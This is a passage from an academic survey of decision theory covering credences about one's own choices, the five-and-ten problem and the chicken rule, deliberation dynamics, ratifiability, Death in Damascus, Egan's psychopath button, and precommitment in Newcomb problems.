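Rabinowicz described Spohn and Levi as arguing that an agent can't have betting rates for her own acts "on pain of contradiction or incoherence". Levi complains that he never held this. He says an agent can coherently have credences about what she will do, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. His argument applies only to credences that also serve as betting rates and so help to determine expected values. Even then, an agent who accepted that principles of choice never rule anything out would not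 contradict herself. Levi admits that his earlier writings did not explicitly state the condition about betting rates.

Levi's second complaint is about the weak form, which Rabinowicz defines as the claim that a deliberating agent never gives an option a probability of 0 or 1. Levi's own version requires only that every option remain a serious possibility, and he thinks that something can be possible even though its probability is 0. For example, an endless series of fair coin tosses could land heads every time, even though the probability of that is 0.

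With these corrections, Levi's position is milder than his slogan suggests. It is close to the claim that an agent's credences about which option they will choose are useless in making the choice. He still endorses the strong form as a norm, but he applies it only to credences that function as credences usually do.

### Bad measurements and missing beliefs

Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate. Similarly, Dora might pay $100 for the bet as part of a plan to attend the concert, but refuse it if she has any doubt about going. Levi answers that this changes the example, because if going to the concert while holding the bet is one of her options, she can't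 doubt that she would carry it out once she chose it.

Levi seems to be right on this point, and Rabinowicz eventually grants that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her options if probabilities simply are betting rates, but he denies that they are. The offer of a bet on your own act gives you a new reason to do it, which changes what the bet was supposed to measure. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying. He really does have that confidence when there is no bet, even though a bet can't measure it.

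Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could measure an option-credence in principle. Dora agrees to a price for a bet that pays $100 if she sees the film, before she knows whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that she will see the film, she expects to break even on either side at a price of $25. At $30 she would expect to lose $5 as the buyer, and at $20 she would expect to lose $5 as the seller. If she judges the deal by the worse of the two sides, she accepts only $25. The deal gives her no new reason to see the film or avoid it, because she has no idea which side she will be on. Rabinowicz concedes that people are almost never so ignorant, so the arrangement isn't practical. But the example shows that option-credences can have some connection with betting.

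Hájek disputes other steps in Levi's argument. He argues that a rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may need time to work out which option is rational, and until then she can't be certain what she will do. He also denies that an option stops being available once you are certain you won't take it. You can be sure that you won't order a shot of petrol with dinner and still be able to order one.

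He adds that the strong form has awkward consequences. Suppose you have studied a stranger's situation and think there is a 70% chance that she will take a certain job. You then discover that the stranger is you. The strong form implies that you must drop the 70% as soon as you start deliberating, although you have learned nothing that counts against it. Or suppose you are deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you choose Iraq. The strong form implies that you can't have a credence about whether she will worry.

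Rabinowicz replies to the argument that option-credences have no use by saying that an agent would have a reason to erase them only if they did some harm. He also suggests that they can save time, because an agent need not closely examine an option that looks unattractive and that they are unlikely to take anyway. Option-credences may also affect the choice itself when they shift during deliberation.

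### Beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher James Joyce, who defends CDT, goes further than Rabinowicz. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), he argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and that agents need beliefs about their own acts in order to understand themselves as free.

Liu and Price (2019) set out Joyce's model of deliberation in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. As you deliberate, your confidence that you will decide on an act rises when the act looks better than the alternatives and falls when it looks worse. When you become certain, you have decided. Forming a belief about the weather this way would be wishful thinking, but a belief about your own decision can make itself true. You may therefore adopt it without evidence, because adopting it supplies the evidence. Joyce accepts that "I am likely to do this, so I should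 do it" is always bad reasoning. He also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do.

Liu and Price think that Joyce's view is much closer to Levi's than either realised. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, so he thinks the agent has beliefs about her act throughout deliberation, while Levi thinks she has none because he doesn't count intentions as beliefs. But they agree that the agent settles what she will do by making up her mind, and that ordinary evidence about her behaviour does not settle it for her.

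The word "credence" causes similar trouble. In Liu and Price (2019), *Heart of DARCness*, the detective Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She discovers new evidence at lunch and is now thinking it over. You could say that her credence is still 75% until she finishes, or that for the moment she has none. Both descriptions fit the same facts about Marple. Liu and Price think a deliberating agent is also between credences, and they consider such gaps harmless. The word "agent" is just as flexible. If your phone predicts your choices from your past behaviour, then you and the phone together have option-credences, even if you alone do not.

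Liu and Price still think the thesis has a core of truth, which they take from the philosopher Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your state of mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are about to do, you normally consider what would be best, and by answering that question you find out what you will do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guest house who asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is deciding, he can answer the second question only by answering the first.

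This explains why option-credences seem odd, and Liu and Price are convincing about Joyce and Levi. It is less clear that deciding excludes the other way of finding out what you will do, and Hieronymi argues in *Prediction and Decision* (2026) that it doesn't. Whether you will do something and whether to do it are different questions. You answer them with different kinds of reasons, but you can have an answer to one while still working on the other. Suppose a friend who knows you well is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment. You believe that you will adopt, but you haven't yet decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you come to see them, you don't need to suspend your belief in her forecast, and if anything, you trust it more.

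Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome's being certain from its being beyond your control. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain, but there is nothing to decide. The adoption may be certain and still depend on your decision. Her example counts against both the strong and weak forms of the thesis, including Levi's version of the weak form. Liu and Price could reply that the belief comes from the friend and plays no part in the decision. That reply would defend the claim that option-credences have no use in choosing, but it would not save either form of the thesis.

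### Consulting your own record

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek defeats most of the arguments for the thesis but overlooks why people want to believe it. She uses a case from Berislav Marušić in which you are considering whether to train for a marathon and have kept about 30% of your past exercise resolutions. If you believe you will stick to the training, you seem to be ignoring the evidence, but if you believe you will probably give up, it is hard to see how you could sincerely resolve to do it.

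Vavova compares this with a marathon that chooses its runners by lottery, where you have a 30% chance of a place and would certainly keep up the training. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on your running in both cases. She argues that you should treat the two cases differently because you can decide not to give up but can't decide to win a lottery. Your record is still useful for planning. For example, a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can avoid making the attempt at a stressful time and ask friends for support. Vavova therefore claims only that deliberation "complicates" prediction.

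She doesn't work out exactly how. She suggests that your credence in failure may be lower than the statistics indicate, because success is up to you. This is hard to accept, since your past resolutions were also up to you and you kept only 30% of them. She also suggests that statistics about your own choices are weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery. That may be true of a short record, but a long record of similar choices could be strong evidence.

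Suppose you have faced Newcomb's boxes ten times and taken one box on nine of them. You look up this record before choosing again, and estimate a 90% chance that you will take one box. The positions differ on what you may do with that estimate:

| Position | What happens to the 90% |
|---|---|
| Spohn and Levi | You may use it to forecast a later choice. It should play no part in the choice you are making now. |
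| Rabinowicz | You can keep it, and it may help you decide how long to spend considering two-boxing. |
| Hájek | It is ordinary evidence about what you will do. You can improve on it with evidence that only you have, such as a slight inclination towards one option. |
| Joyce | You may set it aside, since your developing decision gives you better evidence. |
| Liu and Price | It is what a well-informed observer would expect. You find out what you will do by deciding. |
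| Vavova | It may show which option you find hard to carry out, so that you can plan for the difficulty. |
| Hieronymi | You can believe it, even with certainty, and you still have to decide. |

Most of these writers have everyday choices in mind, where it would be silly to do something merely because you are likely to do it. In Newcomb's problem, your record is also evidence about what is in the box, and using it that way is not a fallacy. The tickle defence requires the agent to make such inferences. The strong form would rule them out whenever the agent's present choice would still be evidence about the box, because an overall probability for the million would then imply an option-credence.

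### The five-and-ten problem

A computer program that can read its own code might not need a record of its past choices to predict what it will do, because its code determines its choice. But researchers have found that such a program can choose badly because of what it proves about its own choice.

In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it gets the note it takes. It reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. It searches all proofs up to some very large length. If it finds a proof that the $5 would bring it more than the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of the following statement, S, would count:

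S: If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So although S looks plainly false, its second half is true if the program never takes the $10, as is any other statement that begins "if it takes the $10".

The other ingredient is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any statement P, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. The argument about the program goes like this:

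1. Suppose S has a proof that is short enough for the program to find.
2. The program finds it and takes the $5.
3. The program gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the program's code and the rules of the game.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves S.
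7. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

The search has a limit, so step 6 strictly needs the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which applies if the limit is large enough.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. We assume that Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P". Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, and so is "L is provable", since one can check the proof of L. Together these give a proof of P, so P follows by our assumption. This shows that if L is provable, then P. That is what L states, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

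The statement "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, but only because the program never takes the $10. "If I take the $10, I get $10" is true for the same reason, and the program could prove that too. Its mistake is to treat the first statement as a reason to leave the $10. An EDT agent has a related difficulty if it is certain that it won't do something, because the usual formula for the value of that act then requires dividing by zero.

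Not every program of this kind fails. One that stopped as soon as it had proved one choice better than the other might first find the ordinary proof that the notes are worth $5 and $10. It would then take the $10, but only because of the order in which it searched.

### The chicken rule

One repair is the "chicken rule", under which the program first looks for a proof that it will take a particular option and, if it finds one, immediately takes a different option. If the only options are a $5 note and a $10 note, a proof that it won't take the $10 is also a proof that it will take the $5, so finding such a proof would make it take the $10.

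Suppose again that S has a short proof. The program can easily prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $10, but S implies that it would get $0. It can't get both amounts, so the two statements prove that it will not take the $10. The chicken rule then makes it take the $10, and S is false. Step 2 of the argument no longer works, so there is no proof that S would be true if it were provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, and the program searches slightly further for proofs about its own choice than for comparisons, it will never find a proof of S and will take the $10.

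The chicken rule never triggers if the agent's axioms are sound, because any proof that triggered it would have a false conclusion. Faulty axioms could make the rule dangerous, since a robot that proved it would not drive off a cliff would then drive off it.

The rule also allows a good deal of self-prediction. It prevents the program from proving, within its search limit, what it will do, but anyone with more time could run the code and see. The program can still assign 99% probability to its choice on other grounds. In effect, the rule builds in Levi's requirement that every option remain a serious possibility, while still allowing the program to have credences about which option it will choose. The program acts against only its own proofs, whereas Scriven's agent wants to defy someone else's forecast.

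### Does the rule defeat the tickle defence?

A participant in an online forum argued that the chicken rule undermines the tickle defence. The discussion was about an EDT agent that invests in shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can read the agent's code, and who knows whether the scandal is coming, sends it an email demanding $1 million. She sends the email in only two situations: there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse.

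The agent knows all this and trusts her predictions. Once it has the email, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent values paying at −$1 million and refusing at −$150 million. It pays, although paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal. An agent that would pay gets the email 99.6% of the time and loses an average of about $1.6 million, including losses from scandals, compared with $600,000 for an agent that would refuse.

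A defender of EDT might say that the agent can read its own code too. It would then know that it is the type that pays, and that the researcher foresaw this. The email would therefore mean that there is no scandal, whatever the agent did next, so the agent could safely refuse to pay.

The forum participant found this implausible, because an agent that considered refusing would also consider that the researcher had foreseen the refusal, which would mean there is a scandal. The chicken rule makes the objection more precise. An agent that follows the rule can't prove that it will pay, since it can't tell whether the rule will be triggered. But it knows that the researcher's prediction is correct, so its choice is still evidence about the scandal, and it pays.

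This is a good objection to the idea that an agent can escape by reading its own code. The agent knows all of the code, which is the common cause of its choice and the researcher's prediction. But it needs to know what the code will make it do, and the chicken rule prevents it from proving that before it chooses. The objection depends on how the researcher makes her predictions. If she relied only on some feature of the code that the agent could identify without working out its own choice, the agent could infer her prediction and the tickle defence would work. The argument is also only a sketch. It doesn't specify how the agent should assign probabilities to what would be true if it refused, when its code may make refusal impossible.

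## When a forecast of one's own choice changes the choice

An agent that can't prove what it will do may still assign probabilities to its options. In Newcomb's problem, as the agent leans towards an option, its probability that the closed box contains the million changes. That may change how good the options look, and so how the agent leans. In the early 1980s the philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as this kind of feedback loop, and his models revealed a problem for the tickle defence.

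### Deliberating in steps

Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate and an agent starts out giving herself a 50% chance of taking both boxes. She then repeats four steps:

1. She works out the probability of the million from her option-credence.
2. She calculates the expected utility of each option.
3. She raises her credence that she will take the option that looks better.
4. She treats the new credence as evidence about the prediction and starts again.

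The simplest rule for the third step makes the shift proportional to the difference in value. With values in millions of dollars, one such rule is:

New credence in two-boxing = old credence + ¼ × (value of two-boxing − value of one-boxing)

The credence stops at 0 or 1 if the sum would go further. The factor of one quarter sets the speed and is arbitrary.

If she follows CDT, she always values two-boxing at $1,000 (0.001 million) more than one-boxing. Her credence that she will two-box rises by 0.00025 a step and reaches 1 after 2,000 steps. Meanwhile, her probability that the million is there falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but this never gives her a reason to move back toward one-boxing.

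If she follows EDT, one-boxing's expected payoff is $799,000 higher, and her credence in two-boxing drops from 50% to 30%, then to 10%, then to zero. Deliberation just delays the choice she would have made anyway, because she learns only which act she is likely to do, and the probability of the million stays at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. Proponents of the tickle defence think she would learn more than which act she is likely to do.

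### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey, whose theory is the standard version of EDT, suggested a shortcut. The agent doesn't have to go through the whole process if she can judge each option by the beliefs she would have at the end of it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) reports that Jeffrey called an option ratifiable if it is at least as good as every alternative, given that she will finally choose it. He put the rule as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

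Suppose the agent has made a final decision to take one box, and so gives a probability of 0.9 to the million being there. If carrying out the decision would tell her nothing more about the box, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has instead decided to take both, the probability is 0.1, and taking one box is worth $100,000 while taking both is worth $101,000. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so a follower of Jeffrey's rule takes both boxes.

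Jeffrey's rule requires a gap between deciding and acting, and he came to doubt the rule because people's slips between the two can be correlated. When they are, as in van Fraassen's example of the prisoners, cooperating can look better to a prisoner even if he supposes he has decided against it.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines ratifiability more precisely. An act is ratifiable if, supposing you do it, no alternative has a higher causal expected utility. To use this definition, you must first judge which facts your acts can't influence. Someone who has done that could apply CDT directly, so ratifiability is little help to an evidential theorist who hoped to avoid causal judgements.

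### An agent who learns from her own inclinations

Eells's original argument assumed that the agent knows her beliefs and desires. In his 1984 version, she learns them as she deliberates. She calculates, notices which way she now inclines, recalculates with that inclination in mind, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells held that the million would then be equally probable given one-boxing or two-boxing, so EDT would agree with CDT.

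Skyrms had already found an obstacle. He granted that the gap between these two probabilities shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of what she will do, and disappears once she is certain. But EDT prefers one box whenever the gap exceeds 0.001, so an undecided agent starts moving towards one-boxing. As she approaches certainty, the gap falls to 0.001, the two options look equally good, and she stops before becoming certain.

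For example, let q be her credence in two-boxing and the gap be 3.2 × q × (1 − q), which is 0.8 when q is one half. She gets stuck when q is about 0.03%. If q falls below that, two-boxing looks better and q rises again, and if q goes slightly above it, one-boxing looks better and q falls back. She ends up taking both boxes only if she started out more than 99.97% sure that she would. Skyrms described the stuck agent as almost sure about taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

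Eells answered that agents feel some urgency to decide, and so avoid lingering in indecision. Huttegger objects that an agent's hurry or patience is not part of her preferences between the options, and that Eells was therefore proposing a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency alone would push her towards taking two boxes rather than one.

### Huttegger's repair

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule that credence moves towards the option that looks better, and changes the assumption about the gap. Skyrms made the gap depend on how sure the agent is of her choice, but an agent can finish examining her motives and still be undecided. Skyrms's stuck agent stops deliberating when the options are tied, even though her choice is still evidence about the box. Huttegger sees no reason for a tie to make her stop.

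In his model, the two conditional probabilities move closer together as the agent deliberates, regardless of which way she is leaning, and once they are equal they stay equal. The table uses the update rule above to compare the three assumptions about the gap between them. In the last column, the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with every step.

| Step | Gap stays at 0.8 | Gap depends on her credence (Skyrms) | Gap halves each step (Huttegger) |
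|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.03% | 10.3% |
| End | 0% | 0.03% | 100% |

The percentages are her credence in two-boxing. In the last column, this credence falls for ten steps. By then the gap has fallen below 0.001, so her credence starts to rise, and about 3,600 tiny steps later she is certain that she will take both boxes.

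As long as the gap keeps closing, she ends up two-boxing from almost any starting point. It is less clear what she then believes about the million. In the example, the two probabilities meet at 0.5, which is strange for someone who began by thinking the predictor was 90% accurate. Huttegger calls this an artefact of making the two probabilities add up to 1. If they can vary separately, they may meet at a different value, but she still takes both boxes.

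Huttegger does not think the gap always closes, because the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she could discover by deliberating. In that case her choice remains evidence about the box, and she might take only one box. He says that such an agent does not see herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule that she accepts as correct. He thinks this position is also uncomfortable for a follower of CDT, who "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

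This exception is larger than it may seem, because the gap must still fall below 0.001, and even a small suspicion that the predictor has noticed something she missed would keep it above that. A predictor's long record of success gives her good reason to suspect this. Huttegger describes an agent for whom EDT and CDT agree, but few people facing Nozick's predictor could be confident that they are that agent.

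Skyrms also proved that any continuous process of deliberation that brings the two theories into line in every problem leaves the agent open to a set of bets that she is bound to lose. His example is a "nice demon" who is never wrong. The agent gets 1 for doing the first act if he predicted it, 2 for doing the second if he predicted that, and otherwise nothing. She starts out 90% sure that she will do the first. Since she is certain that the demon is right, she would give away a ticket that pays $1 if he is wrong. If deliberation later raised her probability of an error to 20%, she would pay 20 cents to get the ticket back, and would end up with the same ticket and 20 cents less.

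To avoid such losses, you must keep believing that the demon is right whichever act you choose. EDT then values the first act at 1 and the second at 2 throughout, so it favours the second. CDT initially values them at 0.9 and 0.2, so it favours the first, which looks better the more you lean towards it. The same bet would work against Huttegger's agent if she started out believing that Newcomb's predictor could not be wrong.

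### When no option dominates

Closing the gap is enough in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing is then better however likely the million is. In other problems, the probability she is left with matters. Sobel invented one in which a man at the cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the screen flashes a message, too fast for him to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. He thinks he is very unlikely to go to the lobby unless the message has influenced him.

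Suppose that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −1 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. He thinks there is a 3% chance that he will go. The probability of popcorn is 90% if he goes and 2% if he stays, so the overall probability is less than 5%. Under CDT, going has an expected value of about −9, and he should stay in his seat. Under EDT, its expected value is 8. As he leans towards going, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn, which encourages him further. Even if the two expected values eventually converged, he could by then be convinced that there was popcorn, so he would still go.

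Jeffrey's rule can fail here too. If the man had decided to go, he would expect popcorn and be glad of his decision. If he had decided to stay and then found himself going anyway, he would suspect that the hidden message had influenced him. Only going is therefore ratifiable, although he has every reason to think the popcorn has run out. Sobel concludes that neither the tickle defence nor ratifiability works as a general solution, and that both looked promising only because people concentrated on problems with a dominant option.

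### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced a harder case in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because Death's appointment book, which is based on reliable predictions made weeks earlier, listed Aleppo. The problem is whether a man who knows that the book is based on such predictions should flee or stay.

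Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and the book is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. If he is 10% sure that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. Under CDT, Aleppo is worth 8.2 and Damascus 1.8, so he becomes more inclined to go to Aleppo. The next table uses the same update rule as before, with a factor of one tenth.

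| Credence in going to Aleppo | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of going to Aleppo | Value of staying in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 74% | 69% | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 36% | 38% | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 59% | 57% | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 45% | 46% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 50% (eventually) | 50% | 5 | 5 |

Each option looks worse as he leans towards it, but the swings get smaller and his credence settles at one half. If he took smaller steps, he would approach one half without crossing it. With a factor of one fifth, he would alternate forever between certainty of Aleppo and certainty of Damascus. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that agents who adjust continuously, or whose adjustments shrink over time, can expect to settle.

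At one half, CDT is indifferent, and the man has to break the tie. Neither city is a ratifiable choice, since he would prefer the other as soon as he had decided. Skyrms proves that someone who knows that she will maximise causal expected utility, and knows how she would break any tie, also knows that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, such a person must be certain that she will two-box before she starts to deliberate. In Death in Damascus no act is ratifiable, so nobody can know both that she will maximise causal expected utility and how she would break any tie.

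### Huttegger's method in Damascus

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, tests Huttegger's method on a version in which fleeing costs 1. Tereza gets 0 or 10 for staying, depending on whether Death is in Damascus or Aleppo, and 9 or −1 for fleeing. Ordinary EDT tells her to stay, since she will probably die either way and needn't pay for the journey. A deliberating follower of CDT becomes indifferent when the probability that Death is in Aleppo reaches 0.45. If Death is 99% accurate, that happens when her credence in fleeing is about 45%. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't fit these payoffs, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.)

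Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. Under EDT, staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y, so the two are equal when x + y = 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, the options are equal when the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing differ by 0.001. Huttegger's process shrinks this difference, so two-boxing always becomes better eventually. Tereza's choice depends instead on the sum x + y, which the process needn't change.

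Khan thinks that the two probabilities should plausibly move towards each other by equal amounts, because both reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more trust. In that case their sum never changes, and Tereza's starting point decides the outcome:

- If x is 0.01 and y is 0.99, the sum is 1, and she becomes certain that she will stay.
- If x is 0.01 and y is 0.79, the sum is 0.8, and she becomes certain that she will flee.
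- If the sum is exactly 0.9, her credence in fleeing stays wherever it began.

So the method gives no firm answer, and it matches the deliberating follower of CDT only by luck. Tereza could reach the same credence by closing the gap in other ways, but only if her two kinds of adjustment ran at exactly the right relative speeds. Khan's result doesn't affect Huttegger's conclusion about Newcomb's problem. The result also depends on what EDT is supposed to match. Khan compares EDT with Joyce's version of CDT, which directs the agent to a particular state of indecision, but not every causal theorist agrees that she has to reach that state.

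### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan used unstable choices of this kind to argue against CDT. In his example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he cares more about staying alive, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Paul doesn't think he is a psychopath, but pressing would be strong evidence that he is, and by the time he has that evidence it may be too late to save himself.

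*Intentions and instability* gives payoffs for a similar button aimed at androids, and they also suit Paul's case. Pressing is worth −95 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he isn't, and refraining is worth 0. CDT favours pressing when his probability of being a psychopath is below 5%. Suppose it is 95% if he presses and 1% if he refrains, and he thinks there is a 1% chance he will press. His overall probability of being a psychopath is then about 2%, so CDT values pressing at about 3, while EDT values it at −90.

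Egan judged pressing the button plainly irrational. He objected that CDT endorses acts that an agent "confidently expects will cause the worse outcome". But Paul doesn't expect this when CDT first recommends pressing, only once he takes the recommendation seriously. As Schwarz points out, Paul can't settle on refraining either, because deciding to refrain would reassure him that he isn't a psychopath, and then pressing would look better.

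Joyce replies that an agent should act only on credences that reflect all the evidence freely available to her, including what she learns from her own deliberation. Paul's first calculation leaves out his new inclination to press. Once he includes it, pressing looks less attractive, and he keeps adjusting his credences until the two options look equally good. With these numbers, that happens when he is about 4.3% likely to press and 5% likely to be a psychopath. Joyce says that CDT's only advice at that point is to pick either option.

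The reply answers the charge as Egan stated it, since Paul no longer expects pressing to turn out worse than refraining. It doesn't fully match Egan's verdict, because CDT still permits pressing. Paul would also have reason to regret choosing to press as soon as he had done so, though Joyce doesn't think that foreseeable regret makes an act irrational. Frank Arntzenius would have Paul perform a mixed act that matches his final credences, so that he presses with a probability of 4.3%. This is closer to what Egan wanted. But in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many such cases Arntzenius's proposal relies on a mistake in calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's proposal.

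Armendt defends CDT without requiring the agent to reach the balancing point. He argues that CDT recommends whatever is best by the agent's current beliefs, and that Egan wrongly holds it to a recommendation based on earlier ones. He thinks Egan's intuition comes from stopping arbitrarily after one step of deliberation, since another step would make the risky act look good again. He agrees with Joyce that an agent with unlimited time would end up indifferent, but thinks someone who has to act sooner may rationally act on the beliefs she has. As a result, if Paul must choose at once, with his initial beliefs, CDT recommends pressing. Joyce's requirement avoids that recommendation only when further thought has no downside.

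Other writers doubt that the example is a special problem for CDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk aversion may explain part of the example's force. That seems plausible when one option risks death and the other is safe, but it can't explain the instability, which would remain even if the stakes were a few dollars.

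If Paul had refrained from pressing many such buttons in the past, he would have good evidence that he isn't a psychopath. But that evidence would make pressing ratifiable only if it kept the probability that he is a psychopath below 5% even on the supposition that he now presses. His record would contain no case of a person like him who had pressed.

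## Whether to become the type the predictor rewards

Newcomb's predictor pays one-boxers far more than two-boxers, so an agent may want to become a one-boxer before the prediction, whether or not it thinks one-boxing is rational. The agent can face three separate choices: which act to take now, which tendency to acquire before the prediction, and which decision rule to follow throughout. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can, without contradiction, plan at one time to take one box and decide at another to take both.

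### Before and after the forecast

Suppose Ben, who follows CDT, can buy a pill that will make him take one box. The predictor is 90% accurate and will examine him next week. If Ben takes the pill, the predictor will probably foresee that he will take one box and fill the closed box, so he can expect $900,000. Without the pill he will take both boxes and can expect $101,000. Because taking the pill would influence the prediction, CDT recommends paying up to $799,000 for it. But if Ben is offered the pill after the predictor has either filled the box or left it empty, taking it would only lose him $1,000. He should then refuse it even if it is free, and take both boxes.

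In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky (2010) makes the same point about an agent that can rewrite its own decision rule. If the agent follows CDT, cares only about money and expects to meet the predictor, it would prefer a rule that makes an exception for Newcomb's problem. If it starts thinking about the problem only once it is in front of the boxes, it takes both. Yudkowsky calls a rule "reflectively inconsistent" when an agent that follows it would rather have a different one.

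The exception doesn't have to cover every Newcomb problem. The dialogue *Why one-box?* points out that two-boxers can agree that you should adopt a rule of taking one box whenever the prediction hasn't been made yet. Suppose one predictor examines Ben on Monday, Ben rewrites his rule on Tuesday, and another predictor examines him on Wednesday. By CDT's standard, his best new rule is to take both of Monday's boxes but only one of Wednesday's.

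Followers of EDT can also want to bind themselves. In Yudkowsky's "Newcomb's Soda", people drink one of two sodas, assigned by chance. The first causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the second a desire for vanilla. Everyone who drank the first soda later receives $1 million, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of the people who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, a follower of EDT values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before drinking, a binding choice of flavour would be no evidence about which soda she will get, so she values vanilla at $501,000 and chocolate at $500,000. She would therefore pay up to $1,000 to commit herself to vanilla.

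Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends. Three took one box and one took both, but all four chose vanilla. Taking one box and choosing vanilla fits neither EDT nor CDT, although followers of either theory would commit to it if they could do so early enough. Four friends' choices are very little evidence about people in general.

Two-boxers can accept that a one-boxer's disposition is worth having. In an example from Pruss (2010), Tamara takes both boxes and gets little. She would have got a lot more if she had been disposed to take one box, but slightly less if she had only taken one box this time, because the prediction would have been the same. So whether she should have the disposition and whether she should take one box are different questions.

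An agent with the disposition to take one box may see a reason to act against it, as did the agent that took one box four times, became sure of the million and then took both. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, argues that if you know you have a one-boxer's character, you should take both boxes, even though you can predict that you won't. He compares this to weakness of will, where people also foresee that they won't do the rational thing. The disposition is valuable only because people who have it usually don't act on this argument.

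### Playing more than once

An agent who will face the boxes again has a causal reason to take one box. Suppose you play ten times, and the predictor always forecasts that you will repeat your last choice. He fills the closed box in the first round. You know how he works, and you want the highest total.

| What you do | Times the closed box is full | Total winnings | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
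| Take one box every time | 10 | $10,000,000 | 10 |
| Take one box nine times, then both | 10 | $10,001,000 | 9 |
| Take both boxes every time | 1 | $1,010,000 | 9 |
| Alternate, starting with both | 5 | $5,005,000 | 0 |

Taking both boxes gains you $1,000 now and costs you $1 million in the next round. A follower of CDT therefore takes one box in the first nine rounds and both boxes in the last, since no round follows it. A follower of EDT does the same, because she knows from her previous choice what is in the closed box. Someone who watched the first nine rounds could not tell which of the two rules she follows. Nor could they infer the predictor's method from his record. He only copies the player's previous choice, yet he is right nine times out of ten about both the best player and the player who always takes both boxes.

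If you don't know which round is the last, you should keep taking one box as long as the chance of another round is above 0.1%. At 0.1%, the expected loss in the next round equals the $1,000 you can gain now by taking both boxes.

A predictor who relies on past choices is easy to exploit once you know his formula. Suppose he fills the box whenever you have taken one box in at least half of the earlier rounds. You could then alternate, starting with one box, and find the million in all ten rounds. You would earn $10,005,000, and he would be right only half the time.

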